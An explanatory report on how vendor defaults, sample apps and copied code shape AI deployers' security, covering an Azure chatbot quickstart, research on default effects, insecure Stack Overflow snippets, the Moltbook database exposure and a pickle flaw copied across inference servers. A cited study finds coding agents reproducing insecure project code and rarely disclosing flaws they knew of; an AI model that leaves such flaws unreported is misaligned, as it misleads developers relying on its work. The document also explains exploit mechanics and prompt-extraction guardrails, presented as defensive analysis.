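# How reference implementations and default settings shape the safety controls AI deployers run

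## What defaults, templates and reference implementations are, and why people keep them

Companies that develop AI models also publish sample applications, configuration files, installation guides and software with preset settings to help other people use the models. Much of this material includes decisions about safety, such as whether a sample chatbot requires users to log in or whether a coding tool asks permission before it runs a command. Somebody at the vendor made those decisions, perhaps only to keep a demonstration short, and the organisation that builds on the material may never review them.

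In this report, a *deployer* is a person or organisation that runs an AI model or AI software built by someone else. A *reference implementation* is code that a vendor or standards author publishes to show how something can be built, often with a warning against production use. A *template* is a file or project that a deployer copies and fills in. A *default* is the setting that applies if the deployer doesn't choose one. A *guardrail* is a control around a model that limits what the model may receive, output or do, such as a content filter or a request for a person's approval.

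### A support chatbot from a quickstart

Suppose a company wants a chatbot that answers support questions from its own help pages. An engineer follows Microsoft's *Use the Azure OpenAI web app*, a guide to a sample chat application for the older, "classic" version of Microsoft's AI portal. Microsoft states at the top of the guide that the app is provided "as is" and only as a sample, and that customers are responsible for their own implementation. This makes the app a reference implementation. The chatbot is working by the end of the afternoon, and Microsoft has made several decisions about it for the company.

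| Matter | What the engineer gets by changing nothing | What it takes to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Login | On, and open only to accounts in the company's own organisation | One setting |
| Content filter | None among the app's own settings; Microsoft's model service applies one underneath | A change in the model service, outside the app |
| Access to data | The model can search whatever documents the engineer connects; the field for per-document permissions is blank | The name of the column that lists the permitted groups |
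| Scope of answers | Limited to questions about the company's data | One value in the configuration |
| Chat history | Off | A tick-box at deployment, and a database that may cost money |
| User feedback buttons | Off | One setting |

The login is an *opt-out control*, which means it is on until the deployer turns it off. Chat history is *opt-in*, so the deployer has to turn it on. A *gated opt-out* is a stricter kind of opt-out control that the deployer can turn off only with the vendor's approval.

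The blank permissions field is easy to miss. The guide offers a block of configuration text to paste in, which is a template in the sense above. The engineer has to fill in some lines in the template before the app can find any documents, but the permissions line is not one of them. If the engineer leaves it blank, the chatbot still works, but any user who can log in may get answers drawn from any document in the index.

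The company would have had different safety controls if it had started from another vendor's quickstart. VentureBeat's *OpenAI open sourced a new customer service agent framework* describes OpenAI's customer-service demo for an imaginary airline. The demo includes one guardrail that rejects off-topic requests and another that blocks attempts to extract the system's instructions. It can also do more than Microsoft's sample, because one component cancels flights after checking the customer's confirmation number. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* divides an agent into a model, the tools it can use to act, and its instructions. The tools a sample includes determine how much damage a bad answer can do. Red Hat's *Add Guardrails to the Lemonade Stand Assistant* assumes that neither the user nor the model can be trusted, so it checks both the user's input and the model's output and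 charts every detection. It leaves alerts out of scope, so a company that copied it unchanged would have a dashboard of detected attacks but nothing to notify staff about them.

### Three routes from vendor to deployer

A deployer can take on a vendor's choice in three ways. It can inherit a setting by running the vendor's service or software and leaving the setting unchanged. It can copy code or a file from a repository, a tutorial or a forum answer. Or it can ask an AI assistant for the code, and because the assistant learned from public code, it may well produce something close to what vendors and tutorials once published. Researchers have found insecure code spreading both through copying and through AI assistants.

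A deployer's initial settings may be the same whether they came from a default, a template or a reference implementation. The difference appears when the vendor fixes a mistake. On a hosted service, the vendor can change a default for every deployer who never touched it, all at once. With installed software, the change arrives only if the deployer installs the update and the vendor applies the new default to existing installations as well as new ones. Some vendors leave existing installations unchanged because a stricter setting can break working systems.

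A copy of a reference implementation stays as it was until someone updates it. If a company has not altered the source code of Microsoft's sample chatbot, an engineer can press "Sync" in the portal to redeploy the app with the current version. If the company has customised the code, someone has to add Microsoft's changes by hand and redeploy. Microsoft advises deployers to pull changes often and to follow the repository for notices, which requires someone to still be responsible for the chatbot long after launch. A *fork*, a separate copy of a code repository, also does not receive the original's fixes automatically.

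Code written by an AI assistant is even harder to fix than copied code, because it may not record where the pattern came from. Unlike someone who copied a file, an engineer using the assistant's code has no source repository to check for changes and may not know that the code is based on a vendor's sample. The assistant may also keep producing the old pattern after the vendor corrects the sample, until it is trained on newer code or consults the current documentation.

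Inheriting a default carries its own risk, because the vendor can loosen it as easily as tighten it, and a deployer who never chose a setting then gets the worse one. A copied setting, by contrast, stays as safe as it was when someone copied it, as long as the conditions around it don't change.

### Why people stay with the default

The usual account gives three reasons why people keep defaults. In *When and why defaults influence decisions*, Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) take these reasons from earlier work and call them ease, endorsement and endowment.

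Ease means that keeping the default takes no effort, while changing it takes time and requires first finding out that there is something to change. For the engineer above, adding chat history means redeploying the app and paying for a new database. Endorsement means that people read a default as a recommendation. If Microsoft ships the app without a chat log, the engineer may conclude that Microsoft thinks one is unnecessary, despite the notice about samples. Endowment means that people treat the default as what they already have and weigh any change as a gain or a loss against it, with losses weighing more. They therefore see removing an existing login as giving up protection, but see adding a missing one as an expense.

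A simpler settings page will change behaviour if people keep defaults because changing them takes effort. It will achieve little if they keep defaults because they see them as the vendor's recommendation, in which case a plain statement that the vendor does not recommend the default setting might achieve a good deal.

### The evidence from pensions

The best-known study of defaults concerns 401(k) plans, the retirement savings plans that many US employers offer. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) compared employees hired before their company introduced automatic enrolment, who had to sign up, with those hired afterwards, who were enrolled unless they opted out. Participation was 86% with automatic enrolment and 50% without it, according to *The Limits of Defaults* (2021), a study of decision time and default effects.

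Many of the automatically enrolled also kept both the default contribution rate and the default investment fund, although few earlier employees had picked that combination when they chose for themselves. This is harder to explain away than the gap in enrolment, which alone could mean only that most people wanted a pension and some never got round to the form. Madrian and Shea attribute keeping the defaults partly to inertia and partly to employees taking the default for investment advice, the first two explanations above.

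Later work has greatly reduced the practical importance of the result. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in the savings rate, or both, between 2005 and 2011. They compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Extrapolating from the first year, as a reader of the early studies might, would put the average increase in savings at 2.6% of income. Including what happened later lowers it to 0.6%. People without automatic enrolment raised their contributions over time and closed much of the gap, many workers left before their employer's contributions fully belonged to them, and departing employees cashed out 42% of their balances.

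Employees were least likely to keep the automatic increases. In a wider set of 21 firms, only 43% of employees accepted the first scheduled increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. So people do override defaults, at least when the default repeatedly reduces their take-home pay. A guardrail that interrupts an engineer's work every day may be more like that yearly increase than like a form signed once, on joining.

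Catching up later helps less with AI safety controls than with savings. A worker who starts saving a year late can make up most of the difference, but a chatbot left open to the internet without a login for its first month may have exposed its documents before anyone thought to add one.

### How large the effect is, and how much it varies

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 datasets from 35 articles, with 73,675 participants. They included only studies that compared an opt-out version of a choice with an opt-in version. They measured the effect with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The average effect was 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), or 0.63 after they adjusted for multiple results from the same study or article. In studies with a yes-or-no outcome, making an option the default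 raised its uptake by about 27 percentage points.

The results varied widely around this average. Of the 58 results, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten showed no significant effect, and two were negative. About 98% of the variation reflected real differences between studies rather than sampling error. Effects were larger in consumer choices and seemed smaller in environmental ones. Two trained coders rated how strongly each study's design involved each of the three explanations. Endorsement and endowment were associated with larger effects and ease was not, but few of the studies had varied how hard it was to opt out, so this is weak evidence about effort. Even after accounting for all these factors, the unexplained variation stayed above 92%.

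Another worry is that journals prefer positive results. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this with a method that estimates which studies are missing from a lopsided set. The results suggested that *larger* effects were missing, and filling them in raised the average to 0.80. They advise caution because one of their tests for bias is unreliable when studies differ this much.

Three years later, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, made a harsher correction to a different and broader body of work. They reanalysed several hundred "nudges", meaning changes to how a choice is presented, from reminders to defaults. After they adjusted for publication bias, the average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04. For changes to the structure of a decision, the category that includes defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, or to 0.23 when they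 used only the most precise estimate from each study. They call the evidence in that category undecided. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, were just as sceptical about the same collection.

The reanalysis should lower confidence in the 0.68, but it probably doesn't overturn the finding about defaults, because it covered a mixture of interventions and did not correct the 58 default datasets separately. Joe Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn (2022) point out in *Meaningless Means #1* that the mixture was odd. Its largest food "nudge" was serving bigger portions of pasta in a cafeteria, which led people to eat more of it. They think default effects are real and may even be under-published, since researchers see little point in demonstrating what everyone already believes.

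Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) raises a more technical objection, that the corrections assume true effects are spread symmetrically around their average, like a bell curve. Under that assumption, an average near zero implies that many negative results went unpublished, since 91% of the published estimates are positive. A lopsided spread, with many tiny effects and a few big ones, would also fit the data without any missing studies. In that case, the positive effects average 0.37, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.60. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* estimates the effect of defaults separately, at 0.58 from 14 results. Its interval, 0.17 to 1.00, excludes zero but leaves the size of the effect very uncertain.

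Defaults usually make people more likely to choose the option already selected, sometimes much more likely, but nobody can yet predict how large the effect will be in a new setting.

### From savers to engineers

AI deployment is a new setting in this sense. The participants in these studies were mostly consumers, savers, patients and potential donors, deciding for themselves, whereas deployers are often engineers working to deadlines for an employer. Expertise might weaken the default's hold, since an engineer can read the configuration and knows what a login is for. Deadlines strengthen it, as does the division of labour, because the person who keeps the default is often not the one who answers for a breach. Professional training doesn't guarantee independence from defaults either. Simmons and colleagues mention in a footnote that doctors' prescribing of generic drugs depends heavily on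 the default.

Deployers may also not realize that they have a choice. An employee who gets a pension form can see that there is a decision to make, but a developer following a quickstart that never mentions access control may keep its default without deciding anything. The pension studies don't really cover this situation.

Engineers notice defaults that get in their way. In *Publish Azure Open AI webapp and mobileapp* (2023), a question on Microsoft's support forum, a deployer of the sample chatbot wants to share it outside the organisation and asks how to make it "completely accessible to anyone with the link". In another thread, *Web App requires authentication(Open AI)*, Oussama Messabih described in 2025 a single setting that switches the login off, and warned that this is not recommended for production. Two forum threads don't show how many deployers use that setting. But deployers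 who want to remove the login have a reason to look for it, while those whose chatbot keeps no history have less reason to look for a setting to change that, because the chatbot works without it.

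## Insecure code copied from Stack Overflow, tutorials and AI assistants

Deployers have little reason to look for insecure code, just as they have little reason to look for a missing chat history. The code compiles, the feature works, and nobody notices the weakness until someone attacks it. Programmers have copied such code from websites for many years, and researchers have measured how far it spreads. Most of their measurements cover phone apps and websites and predate today's AI products, but the same habit of copying carries a vendor's sample code into a deployer's system.

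### Stack Overflow code in 1.3 million Android apps

Stack Overflow is a site where programmers post questions and answer them with short pieces of code, or snippets. In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017) set out to count the Android apps that contained insecure snippets from the site. They collected all the Android posts up to March 2016, about 819,000 questions and 1.17 million answers. They then kept only the snippets that called a library for encryption, secure connections, certificates or logins, which left 4,019, or 3,834 without duplicates.

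Two reviewers labelled each of the 1,360 distinct snippets from answers as secure or insecure, and a third settled disagreements. Insecure snippets included those that used an outdated encryption algorithm, had an encryption key written into the code, or accepted any certificate when connecting. The researchers trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on the whole set. It used only the words and symbols in each snippet and did not analyze what the code did. It marked 1,161 snippets, about 30%, as insecure. In tests, most of the snippets it marked as insecure were insecure, but it missed roughly a quarter of the insecure ones.

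Finding the snippets in apps was harder because Google Play distributes apps in compiled form, where a text search would not find them. The researchers converted the snippets and the apps into graphs that show how data passes from one instruction to the next, then looked for near-identical graphs. Two short pieces of code can share a graph by chance, so the researchers also required matching constants and security function names. Of 1,305,820 free apps, 200,672 (15.4%) contained at least one security-related snippet from Stack Overflow, and 97.9% of these apps contained at least one insecure snippet.

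One insecure snippet, which appeared in 180,388 apps, accounts for most of these cases. When an app opens an encrypted connection, the server presents a certificate to prove its identity, and Android normally verifies it. A developer who keeps getting certificate errors can replace Android's checker with a custom one, but the one in this snippet is empty, so it accepts every certificate. This removes the errors but lets anyone who controls the network between the app and the server pose as the server. The other insecure snippets appeared in 43,941 apps, or 3.4% of the total.

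The empty checker is also the weakest match in the study. Its functions contained no code to compare, so the researchers identified them by name. But Java prescribes those names, so a developer who wrote an empty checker without visiting Stack Overflow would also have produced a match. Of the 183,268 apps with insecure connection code, 182,659 matched a snippet from a question and only 22,040 matched one from an answer. People usually post questions about code they already have, so some of it may have reached Stack Overflow and the apps from the same source. Fischer and colleagues accept that they can't fully prove where the code came from, but they think it very likely came from Stack Overflow, partly because snippets with more views turned up in more apps. The study is good evidence that insecure code was common in Android apps, but weaker evidence of how much of it Stack Overflow supplied.

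Some of the encryption snippets also exposed anyone who copied them to an unsafe library default. They specified "AES", a standard encryption method, without choosing a mode of operation. Java then used ECB, a mode that reveals patterns in the data because it encrypts identical blocks of text identically. One snippet that used ECB turned up in 18,000 apps.

Warnings in the comments didn't help much. Snippets with a security warning underneath appeared in apps more often than snippets without one, perhaps because the posts with warnings had more readers. *Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (Jallow and Bugiel, 2025) traced 2,370 of the original snippets, of which Fischer's team had labelled 687 insecure. Stack Overflow's users had fixed nine of those 687 in seven years. Jallow and Bugiel suspect that few readers know enough cryptography to correct such code. They found a larger change in the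 site's Python code. When they repeated an earlier study with newer data, the share of questions with at least one insecure answer had fallen from 18.1% to 4.9%, though correcting a post doesn't fix the apps that already contain the old version.

### Insecure code is not always exploitable

The labels describe each snippet on its own, so an app that contains an insecure one isn't necessarily exploitable. An attack can succeed only if the app runs the code, the code protects something worth having, and the attacker is in a position to interfere.

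A weak hash function is a serious problem in an app that uses it to protect passwords but harmless in one that uses it to spot duplicate files. The search for calls to security libraries can't distinguish these uses. Some attacks on encryption work only if the attacker can send altered messages to a server and watch how it responds, so code that is vulnerable in one app can be safe in another that encrypts files on the phone. An attacker can exploit the empty certificate check only by controlling the network, as the operator of a public Wi-Fi hotspot does, and even then gains little from an app that only downloads public weather forecasts.

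Fischer and colleagues still consider the empty check dangerous, and cite earlier research that demonstrated such attacks. The affected apps included 4,243 in the finance category, where an intercepted connection could have serious consequences. But they do not estimate how many of the 196,403 apps with insecure snippets an attacker could have exploited.

### Tutorials, and the difference between resemblance and copying

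Unruh, Shastry and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging Flawed Tutorials for Seeding Large-Scale Web Vulnerability Discovery*, used far fewer examples and checked every match by hand. They ran six Google searches that a beginner in PHP, a language for building websites, might try, such as "php mysql user query", and read the first five results for each. Nine of the 30 tutorials contained vulnerable code. Six allowed SQL injection, in which a visitor types database commands into a form and the site runs them. Three allowed cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets code to run in another visitor's browser.

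The researchers turned the vulnerable code into search patterns that kept its structure but ignored variable names, and ran them over 64,415 PHP projects from the code-hosting site GitHub. They read the 820 similar pieces of code this returned and found that 117 were vulnerable. Eight of the 117 were replicas of code from one popular SQL tutorial.

The 820 only share the structure of a tutorial's code. A pattern built from a line that reads a visitor's input also matched a harmless line that reads an ordinary variable. The 117 do have vulnerabilities, but two programmers can easily write the same two careless lines independently. One pattern based on an SQL injection even found a different kind of flaw, which let a visitor choose which file the site opened. Unruh and colleagues report confirming copying only for the eight.

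The study found only eight copies, all in projects that hardly anyone had bookmarked on GitHub. That count is probably too low, since the search began from only nine tutorials and missed any copy into which a developer had inserted an extra line. Still, a reader who sees "117 vulnerabilities" and "tutorials" in the same sentence may misunderstand what the study proved.

In the least popular projects, 80 of 269 look-alikes were vulnerable, compared with two of 23 in the most popular. Unruh and colleagues attribute the difference to the newer database interfaces that well-known projects used, which resist the classic form of SQL injection. If they are right, much of the protection came from a safer tool rather than from each programmer spotting the flaw in a tutorial.

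### Which sources gave working code, and which gave secure code

To test whether a source of help makes code less secure, an experiment can assign developers the source they use. Searching finished apps can't establish this, because developers who rely on Stack Overflow may be less careful to begin with. Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) describe an experiment of this kind, which they first published in 2016 as *You Get Where You're Looking for*.

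In the study, 54 Android developers, most of them students, had 20 to 30 minutes for each of four programming tasks. They had to make a connection secure despite a certificate error, store a user's login details, open part of an app to other apps by the same developer, and add a button that dialled a support number. Each task had at least one secure solution and one insecure one that also worked. Some participants could use only Stack Overflow, some only Android's official documentation, some only two books, and the rest whatever they liked. The participants were not asked to write secure code.

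| Permitted source | Working solutions | Working and secure | Secure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 35 | 18 | 51% |
| Official documentation | 21 | 18 | 86% |
| Two books | 37 | 27 | 73% |
| Free choice | 29 | 19 | 66% |

Acar and colleagues conclude that Stack Overflow helps developers write code that works but is less secure. Participants solved 67% of the tasks with it and only 40% with the official documentation. But both groups produced 18 solutions that were working and secure, from about the same number of attempts. The documentation group wrote fewer insecure programs largely because it finished fewer programs. That improves security if developers who can't finish give up, but a developer with a deadline is more likely to look for help somewhere else.

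This is roughly what happened in the free-choice group. Its members spent time on the official documentation, then often pasted a snippet from Stack Overflow as the time limit approached. Only 17% of the 139 Stack Overflow threads that participants opened during the study contained secure code.

The 14 professional programmers in the experiment finished slightly more tasks than the other participants, but their solutions were no more secure. That sample is too small to settle whether expertise protects people from copied mistakes. Experience may well help people finish a task without making them think about a risk that the task doesn't mention.

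### Warnings and safer examples at the moment of copying

If developers are going to use Stack Overflow anyway, one remedy is to change its pages. Fischer, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Stack Overflow Considered Helpful! Deep Learning Security Nudges Towards Stronger Cryptography*, found that 99.37% of the insecure encryption examples on the site had a secure alternative for the same purpose in another post, so developers were choosing insecure posts when safe code was available.

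Researchers built a modified version of Stack Overflow that used a neural network, trained on 10,558 examples labelled by two experts, to detect insecure code. The page surrounded that code with a warning, attached a note explaining the problem to the risky line, and linked to similar examples in which the network had found no problem. If a user copied the insecure code anyway, the rest of the page blurred.

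The researchers tested this on 27 people, mostly students, randomly assigning 16 to the modified site and 11 to the ordinary one. Everyone had an hour for five Java tasks: choosing an encryption method, generating a key, creating a random starting value for the encryption, selecting a secure version of the connection protocol, and making a program accept only one server's certificate. Neither group heard anything about security beforehand.

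The modified site made a large difference on two tasks. For the key, 84.6% of solutions were secure with the warnings and 40% without. For the certificate, the task affected by the empty checker, 76.9% were secure with the warnings and 33.3% without. Each percentage is based on at most 16 people, so one or two different answers would change it noticeably. Both groups did well at choosing an encryption method (86.7% and 81.8%). On the starting value and the protocol version, fewer than half of the solutions were secure even with the warnings, and the improvement over the ordinary site could have been chance. Across all five tasks, participants using the modified site wrote significantly more secure code, and their code worked just as often.

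The warnings alone did not stop people from copying insecure code, since both groups copied it in the same proportion. But people on the modified site more often discarded the insecure copy before it reached their solution. Fischer and colleagues think the blurred page was the likely reason. They judged the list of safer examples, which attracted only 22 clicks, to be the least effective feature.

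All the insecure solutions to the protocol task came from snippets that the page had clearly marked as insecure. For the starting value, four insecure solutions used code that the network had wrongly recommended. The rest combined pieces of two safe snippets in an unsafe way, which no label on either snippet could have prevented. A vendor that checks its sample code faces the same limit, because the check covers the published sample and not the combinations that deployers make from it.

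Three of the same researchers later tested a change that developers didn't have to notice. For *The Effect of Google Search on Software Security*, Fischer, Stachelscheid and Grossklags (2021) first collected searches from 192 developers and calculated a 22.8% chance that at least one of Google's top three results led to insecure code. They then gave 218 developers three programming tasks. One group used ordinary Google results, and the other used a version that moved secure examples up and insecure ones down. The more developers used the altered ranking, the more secure and functional the code they submitted. This was not true of the group with ordinary results. The order of search results is also a default, since developers can scroll past the top three but the order still influences what they choose.

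### AI assistants as the new source of copied code

Many developers now put these questions to an AI assistant or give the whole task to a coding agent, a program that reads and edits a project's files. In a 2026 survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, 68% used coding agents daily at work, according to *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026).

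Estimates of how often AI-written code is insecure vary widely. An early study by Hammond Pearce and colleagues, summarised in *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), found vulnerabilities in roughly 40% of the code that GitHub Copilot suggested in situations where security mattered. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a later study in which 45% of AI-generated samples failed security tests, and newer and larger models did no better than older ones. It also cites another later study, by Schreiber and Tippe, which examined 7,703 files in public repositories that credited an AI tool and reported a detectable weakness in 12.1%. These results may be compatible, because files from ordinary projects include plenty of code with no bearing on security, and an automatic scan finds only the weaknesses it can recognise.

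Switching AI assistants may not make the code much more secure. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, gave ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini identical requests for routine automation scripts of the kind an office worker without programming experience might run. Every script contained exploitable vulnerabilities. Of 17 types of vulnerability, nine appeared in the code from all three assistants. Training on much the same public code could explain the overlap, though the study didn't test that explanation. Claude Code, another AI tool, reviewed the scripts for vulnerabilities, so the results depend on the accuracy of its review.

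Sun and colleagues studied copying more directly, testing whether agents that find insecure code in a project write more of it. They used models that were current in autumn 2026. In the first experiment, agents wrote small web applications in a repository that already contained finished ones. The finished applications were unrelated to the task, and nobody told the agents to look at them. Compared with working in an empty repository, the share of new applications that were both correct and secure fell by 3.4 percentage points on average when the existing applications were insecure, and rose by 4.4 points when they were secure.

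The second experiment used real projects in C and C++, languages in which failing to check the length of data can let an attacker corrupt a program's memory. The researchers removed a section of code that had once contained such a flaw and asked the agent to write it again. Similar code elsewhere in the project included the safety check in one version and lacked it in the other. The researchers then ran the finished program on an input known to trigger the flaw. Across five models, the share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the surrounding code was insecure. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%. The experiment compared two arranged extremes, and many real projects will contain a mixture of good and bad examples.

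When asked to review the vulnerable code they had just written, three of the agents identified the flaw 69.9% of the time, so ignorance doesn't explain the result. When asked to explain the code, they cited similar code elsewhere in the project 76.5% of the time. But they rarely raised the problem without being asked. GPT-6 Astra's closing messages never mentioned it, and Claude Opus 5.5's mentioned it for 11.8% of the vulnerable solutions.

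Telling agents to follow the project's existing style, an ordinary request, widened the gap between secure and insecure surrounding code to 39–55 points. Reminding them to follow good security practice or avoid copying bugs narrowed it to 11–32 points. Sun and colleagues recommend that makers of coding agents include such security guidance by default, and suggest that a review stage after the code is written may also help. A built-in review would cover developers who don't think to ask for one.

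Sun and colleagues' results suggest that when a company asks an agent to extend a vendor's sample application, the agent will tend to follow the sample's patterns, although the study did not test such applications. New features are more likely to check who is allowed to see each document if the sample does, and a sample without that check may lead to more features that lack it. Similar copying could affect the unsafe use of the ZeroMQ messaging library in AI inference servers and the servers that assistants write for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools and data.

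### Moltbook, a site whose creator wrote no code

Studies that count vulnerable lines of code can miss a platform's unsafe default that an assistant left unchanged, and none of the studies above measures how often assistants do this. The Moltbook incident in early 2026 is a single example of a missing setting.

Moltbook is a social network on which AI agents post and chat. Its creator, Matt Schlicht, wrote on X that he "didn't write one line of code" for it, SecurityBrief UK reported. The site stored its data with Supabase, a service that hosts PostgreSQL databases and is popular for AI-built applications because it is easy to set up.

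A web page can query a Supabase database directly, using a key that any visitor can find in the page's code. The key is meant to be public and works like a project identifier. Row-level security protects the data through database rules that specify which rows each user may read or change. Moltbook didn't have these rules. Gal Nagli of the security company Wiz explains in Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More* that the key is safe to publish if the rules exist, but gives anyone access to the whole database if they don't.

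Wiz's researchers found the key in the page's code and sent the database a request. According to Neowin, the database returned the secret keys of the site's best-known agents. With the rules in place, it would have returned an error or an empty list. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* lists the exposed data as including 1.5 million such keys, 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents. Some of the messages contained users' credentials for other services, including OpenAI.

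An outsider could also write to the database. Anyone with an agent's key could post under that agent's name, as 404 Media reported after a researcher named O'Reilly found the same flaw. Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents* adds that 404 Media confirmed the exposure itself. Moltbook fixed the flaw after at least two parties reported it, according to Okta's *Agents run amok*. Because the site ran on a single database, one fix protected every user from then on, but it could not retrieve data that someone had already copied.

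PostgreSQL leaves row-level security off until somebody enables it for a table. In ChannelLife US's *AI agents expose risks in insecure default databases* (2026), Blair Rampling of Percona, a company that works with organisations running open-source databases, cites Moltbook as an instance of defaults "optimised for developer velocity, not for security". That may be right, but a missing security rule looks the same whether an assistant never created it or someone removed it to get a feature working. Programmers who write their own code forget such rules too. Moltbook was more exposed to this mistake because the person responsible for the site had not written its code, and the site ran well without the rules.

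## One unsafe pattern copied across AI inference servers

Moltbook's creator had not written the site's code, but experienced engineers also spread flaws by copying. Between 2024 and 2026, security researchers found much the same unsafe way of passing messages in six systems for running AI models, including ones from Meta, NVIDIA and Microsoft. Some had copied the code from one another. Meta fixed its version in October 2024, and the others took at least another six months.

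### What an inference server does

An inference server is a program that loads a trained model and uses it to answer requests. *Taming Throughput-Latency Tradeoff in LLM Inference with Sarathi-Serve* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2024) divides the work on each request into two phases. The server first processes the whole prompt and produces one token, which is a word or part of a word. It then generates the rest of the answer one token at a time. The first phase keeps a graphics processor busy, but the second leaves much of it idle, so servers handle many requests together.

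An inference server divides this work among several processes. A scheduler decides which requests to run next, and workers run the model. A large model may not fit on one processor, or even in one machine, so the server splits it among workers, which exchange data as they run it. The processes send messages through sockets, the endpoints of a network connection. Many inference servers manage the sockets with a messaging library called ZeroMQ, or with pyzmq, its Python version.

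### Why pickle is unsafe for messages from strangers

To send an object to another process, a program turns it into a string of bytes, and the receiver rebuilds the object from those bytes. Python's built-in tool for this, pickle, handles almost any object with no preparation. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the reporting of software flaws, explains that pickled data includes instructions for rebuilding the object, and that Python runs those instructions as it reads them. Whoever writes the message can therefore run code on the receiving machine before the receiver can check the rebuilt object. Security researchers call this unsafe deserialisation. Formats such as JSON and msgpack avoid the problem because they are made to hold data, not instructions.

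Pickle is dangerous when used on a socket that strangers can reach, though it does no harm between trusted processes. Several of the inference servers had sockets that accepted connections from every network the machine was attached to, instead of only from the machine itself, without requiring a password or key.

The pyzmq function `recv_pyobj` receives a message and unpickles it in two lines of code. Oligo Security's *CVE-2024-50050* quotes a pyzmq maintainer who agreed that developers should use the function only with trusted sources, but added that Meta, not pyzmq, chose to run it on an open socket. The maintainers then put a clear warning in the documentation and rewrote their examples so that the receiver can verify who sent a message. These changes don't help a developer who copies a finished file from another project instead of reading the documentation.

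### Where the code came from

Oligo Security, which sells software for detecting such attacks, first found the problem in Llama Stack, Meta's framework for building applications on its Llama models. The flaw was in a component called "Meta Reference", which ran the model unless the deployer chose another provider. Deployers who connected Llama Stack to an outside service such as AWS Bedrock were unaffected. Oligo reported the flaw on 29 September 2024, and Meta released a fix eleven days later.

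Oligo Security's researchers then looked at other inference servers and found nearly identical code. In November 2025 the company published the results under the name ShadowMQ and said the code had spread through copying, sometimes line for line.

The evidence of copying varies widely by project and is strongest for SGLang, a popular open-source server whose vulnerable file begins with the words "Adapted from vLLM". Oligo had found the same flaw in vLLM, another open-source server. Sarathi-Serve, a research prototype from Microsoft, started as a fork of vLLM, according to its project description on Ecosyste.ms. Oligo states that Modular's Max Server borrowed logic from vLLM and SGLang, but doesn't show the matching files. For NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Oligo reports only the resemblance.

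The documented copying starts from vLLM. The Hacker News (2025) calls Meta's flaw the root cause, but the evidence doesn't establish that. Oligo found Meta's version first, but Meta may not have written it first, and the report shows no file copied from Llama Stack. Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama* dates Sarathi-Serve's repository to November 2023, before Meta introduced Llama Stack in July 2024, although the unsafe file may be newer than the repository. Meta and NVIDIA may each have called the same convenient pyzmq function independently, just as two Android developers could write the same empty certificate checker.

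### When each project fixed it

The table compares the projects' remedies. A CVE number is a public identifier for a known vulnerability.

| Project | Identifier | Date | Remedy | Time after Meta's fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | 10 October 2024 | JSON instead of pickle | – |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | 29 April 2025 | A secret key to verify the sender | 6½ months |
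| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | 6 May 2025 | No repair; the affected engine was already off by default | 7 months, to the advisory |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | June 2025 | msgpack instead of pickle | 8 months |
| SGLang | None for the flaw Oligo described; several for related flaws in 2026 | Incomplete in November 2025 | Partial fixes; similar flaws unpatched in July 2026 | More than 21 months |
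| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None | Unfixed in November 2025 | None reported | More than 13 months |

Some of these dates need qualifying. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) came out two days before the public CVE record. The June date for Modular comes from Oligo, but the public record at GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, appeared only in November. That record lists every version before 25.6 as vulnerable. Sarathi-Serve's repository last changed in January 2026, and that change may or may not have fixed the flaw.

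Oligo and vLLM's maintainers give different accounts of how the flaw was handled in vLLM. Oligo lists it as fixed because vLLM had replaced its old engine, V0, with a safe one. The maintainers write, in text reproduced in the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-30165 Detail*, that they decided not to fix V0 because the repair would have been "fairly invasive" and V0 had been off by default since version 0.8.0. They advise anyone still using V0 across several machines to secure the network.

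The new default did not protect deployers who were still on an older version or had switched V0 back on, and projects that had copied the old code had no new engine to switch to.

Meta fixed the problem within eleven days of the report, and Oligo describes Modular's patch as quick too, so repairs could be fast once somebody reported the problem. Much of the delay elsewhere therefore probably came before anyone had checked, though Oligo doesn't say when it contacted the other projects. Meta's public record, as reproduced by GCVE (2024), lists only Llama Stack as affected. A company that checked its software against the list of known vulnerabilities would have found nothing there about vLLM or SGLang.

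### SGLang's repeated repairs

Developers also kept writing new code with the same flaw. In November 2025, more than a year after Meta's fix, SGLang's developers added an image-generation component that again combined pickle with an open socket. Igor Stepansky of Orca Security found the flaw in February 2026, along with a similar one in a second component. SGLang's code called pickle's loading function or close equivalents in more than 20 places.

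Both components were off by default, so an ordinary text-only server didn't open these sockets. The image component had a setting for the address its socket would listen on, but the code ignored it, so a deployer couldn't use it to limit the socket to the local machine.

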